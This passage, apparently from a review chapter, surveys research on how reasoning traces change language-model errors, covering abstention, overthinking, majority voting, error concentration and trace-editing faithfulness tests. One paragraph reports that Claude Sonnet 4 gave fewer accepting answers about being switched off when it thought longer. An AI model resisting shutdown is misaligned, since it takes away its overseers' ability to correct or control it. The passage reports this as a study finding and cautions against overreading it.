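A model can have almost the same error rate with thinking on and off and still make different mistakes. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluWorld*, using small simulated worlds where a program can determine whether any statement is true. One set of worlds consists of grids with rooms, objects, doors, fire and rising water. The model reads a description of what an agent has observed and answers questions about what is in view, what was in an earlier room, and what will happen next, such as which squares will be passable after the flood has spread. The table gives the percentage of false answers for two Claude models from Anthropic, with thinking off and on.

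| What the question tests | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reading what is in view | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Memory: tracking earlier observations | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Cause and effect: predicting outcomes | 19.7 | 24.0 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| Uncertainty: recognising missing evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Several of these together | 7.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
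| All questions | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

Thinking changed each model's overall error rate by half a point, but both models made less than half as many perceptual errors and about a quarter more causal ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a perceptual question by reading the description more carefully, while a prediction requires it to imagine a series of states, and a longer trace gives it more chances to invent a false one. This is plausible, but they did not test it by checking where the false states first appeared in the traces.

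In the other worlds, thinking did not make these models worse at cause and effect. On chess positions, causal errors fell slightly with thinking, from 49% to 44% for Sonnet and from 50% to 48% for Opus. Other chess errors fell much further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 48.3% of all chess questions without thinking and 0.3% with it. On questions about records of work in a computer terminal, Sonnet's accuracy rose steadily with more thinking, from 79.2% to 86.2%, and it improved on every type of question. Something about the grid worlds seems to explain the difference, perhaps their unfamiliar physics or the notice-boards that sometimes contradict what the agent has seen.

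Liu's group normally allowed 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer, so a model with thinking off had little room to work anything out. This probably exaggerates the benefit of thinking in chess and in the terminal. It also makes the causal result in the grid worlds more surprising, because the model with less room did better there.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions lack the information needed to answer them. If the library question omitted the number of loans, the model should say so. Writing a trace could help the model notice the omission, but it could also lead the model to assume a number and calculate with it.

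*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training emphasises. But the models compared had been trained differently, so the result is better evidence about how developers trained reasoning models in 2025 than about the effect of writing a trace.

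Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used video. They generated 1,404 pairs of simulated physical scenes, each with one version that determines the answer and one that does not. For example, a wall may hide a collision, or the video may stop before a tumbling die comes to rest. Rewarding abstention alone would favour a model that always abstains, so they combine three quantities:

score = accuracy × max(0, R − F)

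Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. R is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, and F is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model scores zero if it always abstains (R = F = 1) or never abstains (R = F = 0).

The effect of thinking on abstention varied by model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions with thinking and 34% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% whether or not its reasoning budget was lowered. The thinking variant of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and video, abstained on 29%, compared with 38% for the non-thinking variant. The two Qwen variants are separate models, so this difference may come from training. Still, in a sample of the thinking variant's invented answers, about a quarter left out doubts that the trace had expressed.

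Changing the prompt can reverse the order. When Pramono and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Qwen's thinking variant rose to 74% and the non-thinking variant to 66%. The thinking variant also abstained more often on answerable questions, so their combined scores were almost equal, at 0.446 and 0.441. The instruction had a much larger effect than thinking did. A test without it mostly measures whether a model abstains unprompted, and the effect of thinking on that may not carry over to a system that is instructed to abstain when unsure.

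The amount of reasoning also affects accuracy, but accuracy does not always rise or fall steadily with it. On HalluWorld's terminal questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine", GPT-5.5 was less accurate at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning, but its accuracy was highest at high effort (84.3%). Comparing no reasoning with only one effort level would have missed this pattern.

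### Making the trace longer

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as traces get longer. They used two set-ups. In the controlled set-up, they asked for more or less thinking by combining a token budget with prompts that ranged from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or, for OpenAI's models, by changing the effort setting. In the natural set-up, they left the length to the model, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

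Ranking five responses to the same question by length prevents hard questions from making up most of the long traces. But a trace may be long because the model has already made a mistake and is struggling, so the error would explain the length. Asking for a longer trace avoids that problem, but a word like "ultrathink" may also imply that the question is difficult. A decline in accuracy with longer traces is therefore more convincing if it appears in both designs.

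In the simplest task, Gema and colleagues told models that you have an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits you have. Between the statement and the question, they inserted up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, or snippets of computer code. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with no thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long traces in both set-ups. In its traces, it tries to use every piece of information in the prompt, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the distractions. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest. It did not fall in the same way when the model was asked for longer traces, so R1's long traces look more like a symptom of the problem than its cause.

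Another version imitated famous puzzles. One question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve it. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. Applying a familiar method to the wrong question is a different error from being distracted by irrelevant details, and removing those details would not fix it.

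In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. Giving it 8 or 16 worked examples largely corrected this. With longer controlled traces and no examples, only three of the nine models clearly got worse, and Qwen3-32B improved.

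The last of the main tasks used logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements of people and properties. Long traces should help with these puzzles, and the budget of 16,000 tokens was ample, since even the largest need only about 6,400 when solved directly. Yet when the models chose how long to reason, their longest responses tended to be the least accurate. The models worked through the clues in order in the short responses, but in the long ones they tested one arrangement after another and kept doubting deductions they had already made. When the researchers set the budget, the results were much noisier, and Opus 4 got better, then worse, then better again. Here too, much of the decline in accuracy in the longer responses probably arose because the models reasoned for longer when they were failing to solve the puzzle.

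Longer thinking can also change what a model says it prefers. When asked how it would feel about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an accepting answer 60% of the time with little thinking and 47% with a lot. The rate for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 71%. Sonnet 4 was the only model to show a consistent decline on this question, and trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These are answers to a questionnaire, so they do not show that Sonnet 4 would resist a shutdown.

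The researchers built or chose these tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high as traces grew, even on one set with irrelevant sentences. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may no longer have some of these problems or may have new ones.

The way questions are selected can also exaggerate the benefit of shorter reasoning. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark questions and picked the 115 on which small models beat large ones. On these, a limit of 10 to 50 words raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points. But he had chosen the questions partly because large models failed them under the original prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have led the models to answer some of them correctly. A fair estimate would require choosing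 the questions in one set of runs and measuring the effect in another, or applying the limit to all 1,485. Even on the selected questions, asking for the answer alone produced lower accuracy than asking for a brief response, so some reasoning was useful.

### Right partway through, wrong at the end

Comparing whole traces cannot show whether a model had the right answer and then lost it. Caldarella and colleagues look for this inside a single trace. They let the model finish, then split the trace into steps at the line breaks. They cut the trace off before the first step and after every step, each time adding a sentence saying that the model has suddenly got the answer, followed by the opening of an answer box. The model has to fill in the box, and a second model extracts what it wrote. Cutting a trace short can also test whether the answer depends on the missing part, but Caldarella and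 colleagues use it to find when the right answer first appears.

An invented trace for the library question shows how this works.

| Last step the model has written | Forced answer |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| The shelves hold 72 books | 102 |
| After lending 15, the library has 57 | 87 |
| The donation is 30, which makes 87 | 87 |
| But "twice as many" could mean twice the remaining 57, which is 114 | 171 |
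| 57 + 114 = 171 | 171 |

The first correct prefix, the shortest opening part of the trace that yields the right answer, ends at the third row. The model went on to give the wrong answer, 171, which Caldarella and colleagues call harmful overthinking. If it had ended on the right answer, 87, the reasoning after the third row would have been unnecessary but harmless, which they call verbose overthinking. The harmful rate is the share of questions on which at least one prefix gives the right answer but the full trace gives a wrong one.

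They applied the method mainly to models that reason about images, on tests of diagrams, mathematics and visual questions. On most of the questions they could solve, the models needed few or no reasoning steps before first reaching the right answer. An ideal stopping rule that ended each trace at the first point from which the model answered correctly would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, more than the models had gained from their reasoning training. On text-only questions, the rule would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8% with full traces to 77.9% on GPQA, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on AIME.

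The accuracy gain from the ideal stopping rule is the same quantity as the harmful rate. The rule gets a question right whenever any prefix of the trace leads to the right answer, so its accuracy equals the normal accuracy plus the harmful rate. On GPQA, for instance, a normal accuracy of 55.8% plus a harmful rate of 22.1% gives 77.9%. The large gain is therefore not separate evidence that harmful overthinking is common.

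A judge model compared the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 harmful cases to identify what went wrong. Most of its labels were for misreading the image or for faulty logic, such as changing an answer without a reason, and few were for arithmetic errors. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right and answered five. The proportions depend on the judge's labels, but they are consistent with the overturned answers on TriviaQA, where reasoning also seemed to lead the models away from answers they could otherwise give correctly.

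After the first prefix that gave a correct answer, the chance that the model was still right fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 further steps. Traces that long probably come from the questions that are hardest for the model, so the same number of extra steps might reduce accuracy much less on easy questions.

No real system can use the ideal rule, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. Caldarella's group also tried a practical rule that stops once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. Waiting for five unchanged answers cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two cut the average to 5.1 steps, with 63.2% accuracy. Since accuracy fell, the rule must have stopped some traces that would have gone from a wrong answer to the right one. A model might often reach the right answer partway through a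 trace with nothing to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

### Lucky guesses

One objection to the ideal rule is that it accepts the first right answer among all the forced answers, so a model that guessed repeatedly would also appear to reach the right answer and then lose it. In a trace with 100 steps, there are 101 chances for a correct guess.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that if the answers were random, harmful overthinking should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where random guesses are more often right, as on free-form questions. But among questions that the models got right at some point, the rate was 0.11 for multiple choice and 0.24 for free-form answers. This counts against guessing as the whole explanation, although the two sets of questions also differ in difficulty and subject. Harder questions tend to have longer traces, which give a model more chances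 to guess right and then change its answer. A better test would put the same questions in both formats.

A rough check using the published figures suggests that luck could account for the entire GPQA result. Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 44.2% of the questions, and in half of those cases (22.1% of all questions) its trace had given the right answer at some point. Each question has four options. Suppose that, when the model ended on a wrong option, it had also tried some of the other three at random. Trying one would give it a one in three chance of hitting the right option, and trying two would give it a two in three chance, so an average of one and a half would produce the observed half. That much wavering seems quite possible, since the traces averaged 125 steps.

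Luck explains much less on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen3's traces averaged about 372 steps. Even if the forced answer at each step were an independent random number, only about 31% of traces would include the right answer at least once, but four in five of the traces that ended in a wrong answer did. A model may narrow the possibilities well before it solves a problem, so its guesses could be better than random. The sample also seems very small. All of Qwen3's AIME percentages are exact twelfths, as they would be with 12 problems. In that case, "four in five" would mean four traces out of five.

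Caldarella's group also repeated the analysis for one model with three random seeds, two wordings of the stopping sentence and two answer extractors. The position of the first right answer stayed similar across questions, which makes pure noise a less likely explanation. This does not rule out a stable bias, because a model that always favours option B before working anything out will consistently be "right" early whenever B is correct.

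An evaluator could use the same forced answers to control for guessing. For each multiple-choice trace that ends wrong, the evaluator would check which of the options the model did not finally choose had appeared among its earlier forced answers. If the right option appeared no more often than the unchosen wrong ones, the apparent losses would be what guessing produces. Any excess would estimate how often the model had real evidence for the right answer and then abandoned that answer.

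## Repeated sampling and majority votes

A self-consistency vote removes mistakes that appear in only a few samples but keeps any mistake that most samples share. Its success therefore depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as how many there are.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency, tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 56.5% right when it wrote one trace and always chose the most likely next token. With a majority vote over 40 sampled traces, it got 74.4% right. PaLM gained only 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and a 20-billion-parameter model gained only 3.2 points on GSM8K. These models are long out of date, but the reason voting helped them still applies.

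### Winning with a minority of the samples

If a question has only two possible answers, a vote helps only when each sample is more likely to be right than wrong. Let p be the chance that a sample is right. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, uses a standard inequality to show that when p is above one half, the majority of n independent samples is right with probability at least

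1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent sample. When p is above one half, the chance that the majority of n samples is right approaches 1 as n grows. When p is below one half, that chance approaches 0, so extra samples make the result worse.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the samples, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. Suppose a model answers the library question with 87 in 40% of samples and gives each of six wrong answers in 10%. Then 87 leads every other answer by 30 percentage points, and a large enough vote will almost certainly return it. If the other 60% of samples all give 171 instead, a single sample is still right 40% of the time, but a large vote will almost certainly return 171.

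In this situation, Aksu's lower bound on the probability that the vote is right is 1 − (M − 1) exp(−nθ²/2), where M is the number of possible answers, n is the number of samples, and θ is the right answer's probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer. With seven possible answers, 100 samples and θ = 0.3, the vote is right at least 93% of the time. On a whole benchmark, as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one, because voting doesn't help on the others.

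### How many votes the samples are worth

Eight samples can carry much less information than eight independent votes. Let Xᵢ be 1 if sample i is wrong and 0 if it is right, let v be the variance of each Xᵢ, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two samples. The average of N such variables has variance

v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of M independent votes has variance v / M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

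M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts with correlation r = 0.3, which are equivalent to 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. As the number of attempts N grows, the equivalent number of independent votes M approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a million attempts are equivalent to only about 3.3 votes.

For any one question, the samples are independent, because the model draws each one with fresh random numbers. Their errors are correlated only across a set of questions, because a wrong answer suggests that the question is hard for the model and that its other samples are probably wrong too. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. The success rates then have a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, a single result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the correlation r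 is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Eight samples are equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes.

The formula treats all wrong answers alike, so it gives the same result for a model that always answers 171 as for one that gives a new wrong answer each time. To predict the outcome of a vote, a researcher also needs to know how often the wrong answers match.

### The collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a preprint by a single author, measures this with the collision index. It is the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the samples of one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

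C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose eight samples of the library question give the correct answer, 87, three times, 171 four times and 102 once. Five samples are wrong, so C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. The vote returns 171, by four to three. If the five wrong answers had all been different, C would have been 0 and the vote would have returned 87, even though the same three samples out of eight were right.

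Althoubi used the index to test whether writing a trace makes a model's errors more alike. He drew eight samples per question from each of eight model settings, for a total of 74,944 samples on 1,171 questions. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond with four options and MMLU-Pro with ten. Four of the settings were Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking on and off. The other four were two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. The Qwen3 comparisons matter most because they keep the weights fixed. The table gives the average collision index over questions with at least two wrong samples.

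| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose with thinking in all ten comparisons. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons are not fully independent, because both models belong to one family and answered the same questions, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. On multiple-choice questions, errors spread evenly over three wrong options would give an index of 0.33, and over nine wrong options 0.11. The index is far above these baselines both with and without thinking.

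Thinking makes the models more accurate, so the two averages cover different questions. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had at least two wrong samples on 117 questions with thinking off, but on only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions where both modes had at least two wrong samples. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original analysis. Most of these increases were individually too uncertain to rule out zero, so the conclusion depends on all nine being in the same direction.

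Althoubi also found that thinking cut the number of distinct answers on the open-ended tests to between 43% and 65% of the number without thinking. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is right more often will give fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

The study does not establish why a trace would concentrate errors. Writing out the steps may prevent arithmetic slips, which can produce almost any number, but not misreadings, which tend to produce the same number each time. If so, a model that writes out its steps on the library question would make fewer random errors but still sometimes answer 171. Researchers could test this by classifying the errors in the wrong traces as slips or misreadings.

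### Fewer questions left for the vote

Althoubi found no clear overall loss in the usefulness of voting, although more concentrated errors should make it less useful. Thinking also reduced the number of questions on which the distribution of errors could affect the vote. If most samples are right, the vote is right regardless of how the wrong answers are distributed. Across the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right averaged 36.9% with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. The reduction was largest in mathematics and smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where the share fell from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

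The raw gains from voting are misleading because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning settings and 3.5 points for the other four. But voting removed 31% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's errors with thinking on and 32% with it off. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it removed 29% and 30%. Althoubi concludes that the two effects of thinking roughly cancel. The MATH-500 results fit this well, but voting helped the reasoning models more on the other four benchmarks together, removing 16% of their errors compared with 9% of the other models' errors.

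A more direct test uses only questions where some samples are right but fewer than half. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the vote still gave the right answer on 6.7% of these questions with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it did so on 14.9% and 20.1%. The lower rates with thinking on would be expected if thinking makes wrong samples agree on the same answer more often, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance, and Althoubi does not treat the result as confirmation.

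### Errors that vary more as traces lengthen

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to find the opposite, that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the individual samples differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from variation between samples.

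The split is easiest to calculate with squared distances. In the library example, three of the eight samples answered 87, four answered 171 and one answered 102. The average of the samples is (3/8, 4/8, 1/8) and the right answer, 87, is (1, 0, 0), so bias² is (5² + 4² + 1²) / 64 = 42/64. The variance is 1 − (3² + 4² + 1²) / 64 = 38/64. The total error is 80/64, and the error-incoherence is 38/80, or 47.5%. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they report the same pattern with squared distances.

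| Eight answers to the library question | Result of the vote | Collision index | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 87, four 171, one 102 | Wrong | 0.6 | 47.5% |
| Three 87, five different wrong answers | Right | 0 | 62.5% |
| One 87, seven 171 | Wrong | 1 | 12.5% |
| Five 87, three 171 | Right | 1 | 62.5% |

Error-incoherence counts variation between right and wrong answers as well as variation among wrong answers, so it is not simply the reverse of the collision index. If all the wrong answers to a question are the same, the collision index is 1, and the squared-distance version of error-incoherence equals the share of samples that are right. A trace that raised accuracy and made the remaining errors more alike could therefore increase both measures.

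Hägele and colleagues sampled Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer traces, but those questions were also harder. To control for difficulty, they split each GPQA question's samples at the median trace length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves had similar accuracy. They found a similar pattern for coding agents that took more actions.

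As in the experiments by Gema and colleagues, though, a long trace may result from an attempt that is already going wrong. When Hägele and colleagues instead increased the reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence is therefore higher in traces that happen to run long, but there is no evidence that asking for more reasoning raises it.

These results seem to conflict with Althoubi's mostly because the two studies varied different things. Althoubi compared models with and without a trace, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter traces from models that always reason. A trace could lead most samples to one answer, while the samples in which the model struggles run long and reach different answers. Althoubi also cites a 2025 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping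 point made their answers more varied and less accurate. To compare the two studies' findings directly, researchers could run the same model on the same questions with no trace and with traces of several set lengths, and calculate both measures each time.

Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from groups of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, but the bias did not change.

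Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that when capable AI systems fail on hard tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That inference goes well beyond these measurements, because a consistent mistake on an exam question is weak evidence about whether a model has a goal. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a system towards a badly specified objective.

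### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Many systems treat agreement among samples as a sign that the answer is right. Researchers often assess this signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. In Althoubi's Qwen3 comparisons, agreement was informative, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96. It was slightly less informative with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500. The difference was absent on some benchmarks and in the comparison between model families.

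Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can do on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model with accuracy a knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest, with chance c of being right. Then K = (a − c) / (1 − c). No signal from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

The 12-billion Gemma-3 model got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right, where a guess had a 25% chance of being right. On this account, it got only 18% of the questions right without guessing, and 53% of its right answers were guesses. Its agreement score of 0.605 is better than it looks, because the maximum was 0.735.

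A model's samples can agree strongly and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples agreed strongly on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. Althoubi reports that shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of Ding's majority answers from 50% to 29%. Althoubi also notes that the runs came from a graduate course and did not record exact model versions, so the 48% is not a precise figure for any one version of GPT-4.1.

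In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most likely token and drew 15 further samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models of nine sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models, so checking whether answers agree could become a less useful way to detect errors as models improve.

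They also tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples do not differ in meaning. Self-consistent errors also do not disappear with scale, which is a more informative result.

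Asking a different model may expose an error that resampling the same model cannot. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But models' errors are not fully independent. In an exploratory check with three Claude models, Ding found that confident errors recurred across companies' models more often than chance would predict.

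### Most questions harmed, average unchanged

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Accuracy fell by 46 or 47 percentage points on the worst-affected questions, but rose by as much as 66 or 70 on a few others.

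These results are compatible because a vote exaggerates the model's existing tendency on each question. Suppose a model's samples are right 20%, 20% and 60% of the time on three questions, and the most common answer is wrong on the first two. A vote over many samples changes these rates to about 0%, 0% and 100%. Accuracy falls on two of the three questions, but the average stays at 33%.

Someone who needs one answer to each question is no worse off with voting in this example, so a count of harmed questions is a poor measure of how much harm voting does. That count matters more to someone who asks the same hard question repeatedly. Single samples would sometimes be right and would visibly disagree with each other, whereas repeated large votes would return the same wrong answer every time.

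### Attempts to improve the vote

A vote could give more weight to more trustworthy samples. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022, weighting each sample by its probability, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the 74.4% from a plain count, because the model gave its correct and incorrect samples similar probabilities.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight model settings and five benchmarks. The weights were based on signals such as token probabilities, trace length and the model's assessment of its own answer. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was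 right in 56.3% of the others. With so few changed answers, the tests could easily have missed a small benefit, but a large one seems unlikely for these models and signals.

A weight can also favour wrong answers. In a combined selector, a higher probability for the answer tokens counted in favour of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer with thinking off, but against it with thinking on. With thinking on, the model may have settled on its answer during the trace, so the final probability reflects how firmly it settled rather than whether it was right. The reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter model.

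Another approach is to make the samples less alike by giving the model different instructions. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The system used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to make eight attempts at each problem and took a vote, giving slightly more weight to confident attempts. For some attempts, the prompt gave a different instruction, such as to try small cases first, work backwards or classify the problem before solving it.

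Twenty-one runs using only the original prompt solved an average of 39.3 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Single runs of three prompt mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. These scores make a large benefit from diversity unlikely, but single runs this close to the average cannot establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity gives worse results. One prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it, so a single good run can be misleading.

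Nitarach argues that different prompts had nothing to improve because the attempts were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, but the evidence for this is an artefact of the calculation. For each problem, Nitarach compared the share of pairs of votes that were both right with the square of the overall share of right votes. Both quantities come from the same N votes, so the formula always reduces to −1/(N − 1). Eight votes therefore give −0.143 whether two or six are right. A more plausible explanation is that the alternative prompts made individual attempts worse. When each of the three prompts was used for all eight attempts, the scores were 37, 39 and 36, although each of these is also a single run.

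The right answer was often among the attempts but lost the vote. According to the competition's organisers, at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Part of the gap between this and the score of 39.3 comes from comparing 20 attempts with eight, but a better way of choosing among the answers could recover the rest.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, let the model write a new ending, and check whether the answer is the same. If it is, the answer gets a full vote. If the two endings disagree, each answer gets half, a quarter or an eighth of a vote, depending on the version of the method. In all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks, right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b on difficult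 science problems, 66.0% of right answers reappeared, compared with 22.3% of wrong ones.

The case of two possible answers shows how this could rescue a minority. Let p be the chance that the original answer is right, and let R and W be the chances that a right and a wrong answer reappear. When the endings disagree, each answer gets the same partial vote, so these votes cancel out. The right answer then wins a large vote if p × R is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means

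p > W / (R + W)

With R = 0.660 and W = 0.223, p needs to exceed only about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. The true threshold is probably higher for hard questions, because right answers reappeared less often on them.

Iwase and colleagues compared the methods by the number of tokens they used, including those in the new endings. Prefix consistency came within 1% of the full gain from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It was also the best predictor of correctness in 15 of the 20 combinations. On AIME 2025, it did not help one model whose single samples were already right 90% of the time, and it used more tokens than a plain vote.

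This does not contradict Althoubi's negative results. The weights Althoubi tested came from samples the model had already written, whereas prefix consistency obtains new evidence by running the model again. However, the new ending continues from the first part of the old trace, so an early misreading remains. If the first part of a library trace states that the donation is 114 books, the model will probably arrive at 171 again. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, 61.7% of wrong answers reappeared when the ending was regenerated. The method therefore seems better suited to finding late slips than the shared misunderstandings that cause a plain vote to fail.

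In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the content of the traces instead. Their system, AgentAuditor, lines up the traces of several model instances and finds where they diverge. Another model then compares the reasoning on each branch. On the library question, that model would have to decide whether "twice as many" refers to the 15 books lent or the 57 remaining, without treating the number of traces on each side as evidence.

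With small Llama and Qwen models, using an auditing model to compare the branches raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points over majority voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one instance was right, this method chose the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K. Majority voting scores zero on those cases by definition, so the overall gain is the fairer comparison. Some of that gain may come from the auditing model solving the problem itself, which it can do when the remaining branches disagree.

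## Experiments that edit the trace

If a step matters to the answer, changing the step should sometimes change the answer. Researchers therefore test whether an answer depends on the trace by editing the trace, giving it back to the model, and comparing the new answer with the original.

If editing the trace changes the answer, the model must have used the trace in some way. Most of the difficulties with these experiments come from unchanged answers, which are much harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered step, repaired it, or found the same information elsewhere in the trace or in the question.

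### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the edits that most later work builds on. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight multiple-choice tests. The table applies their edits to the library question.

| Edit | Applied to the library trace | What it tests |
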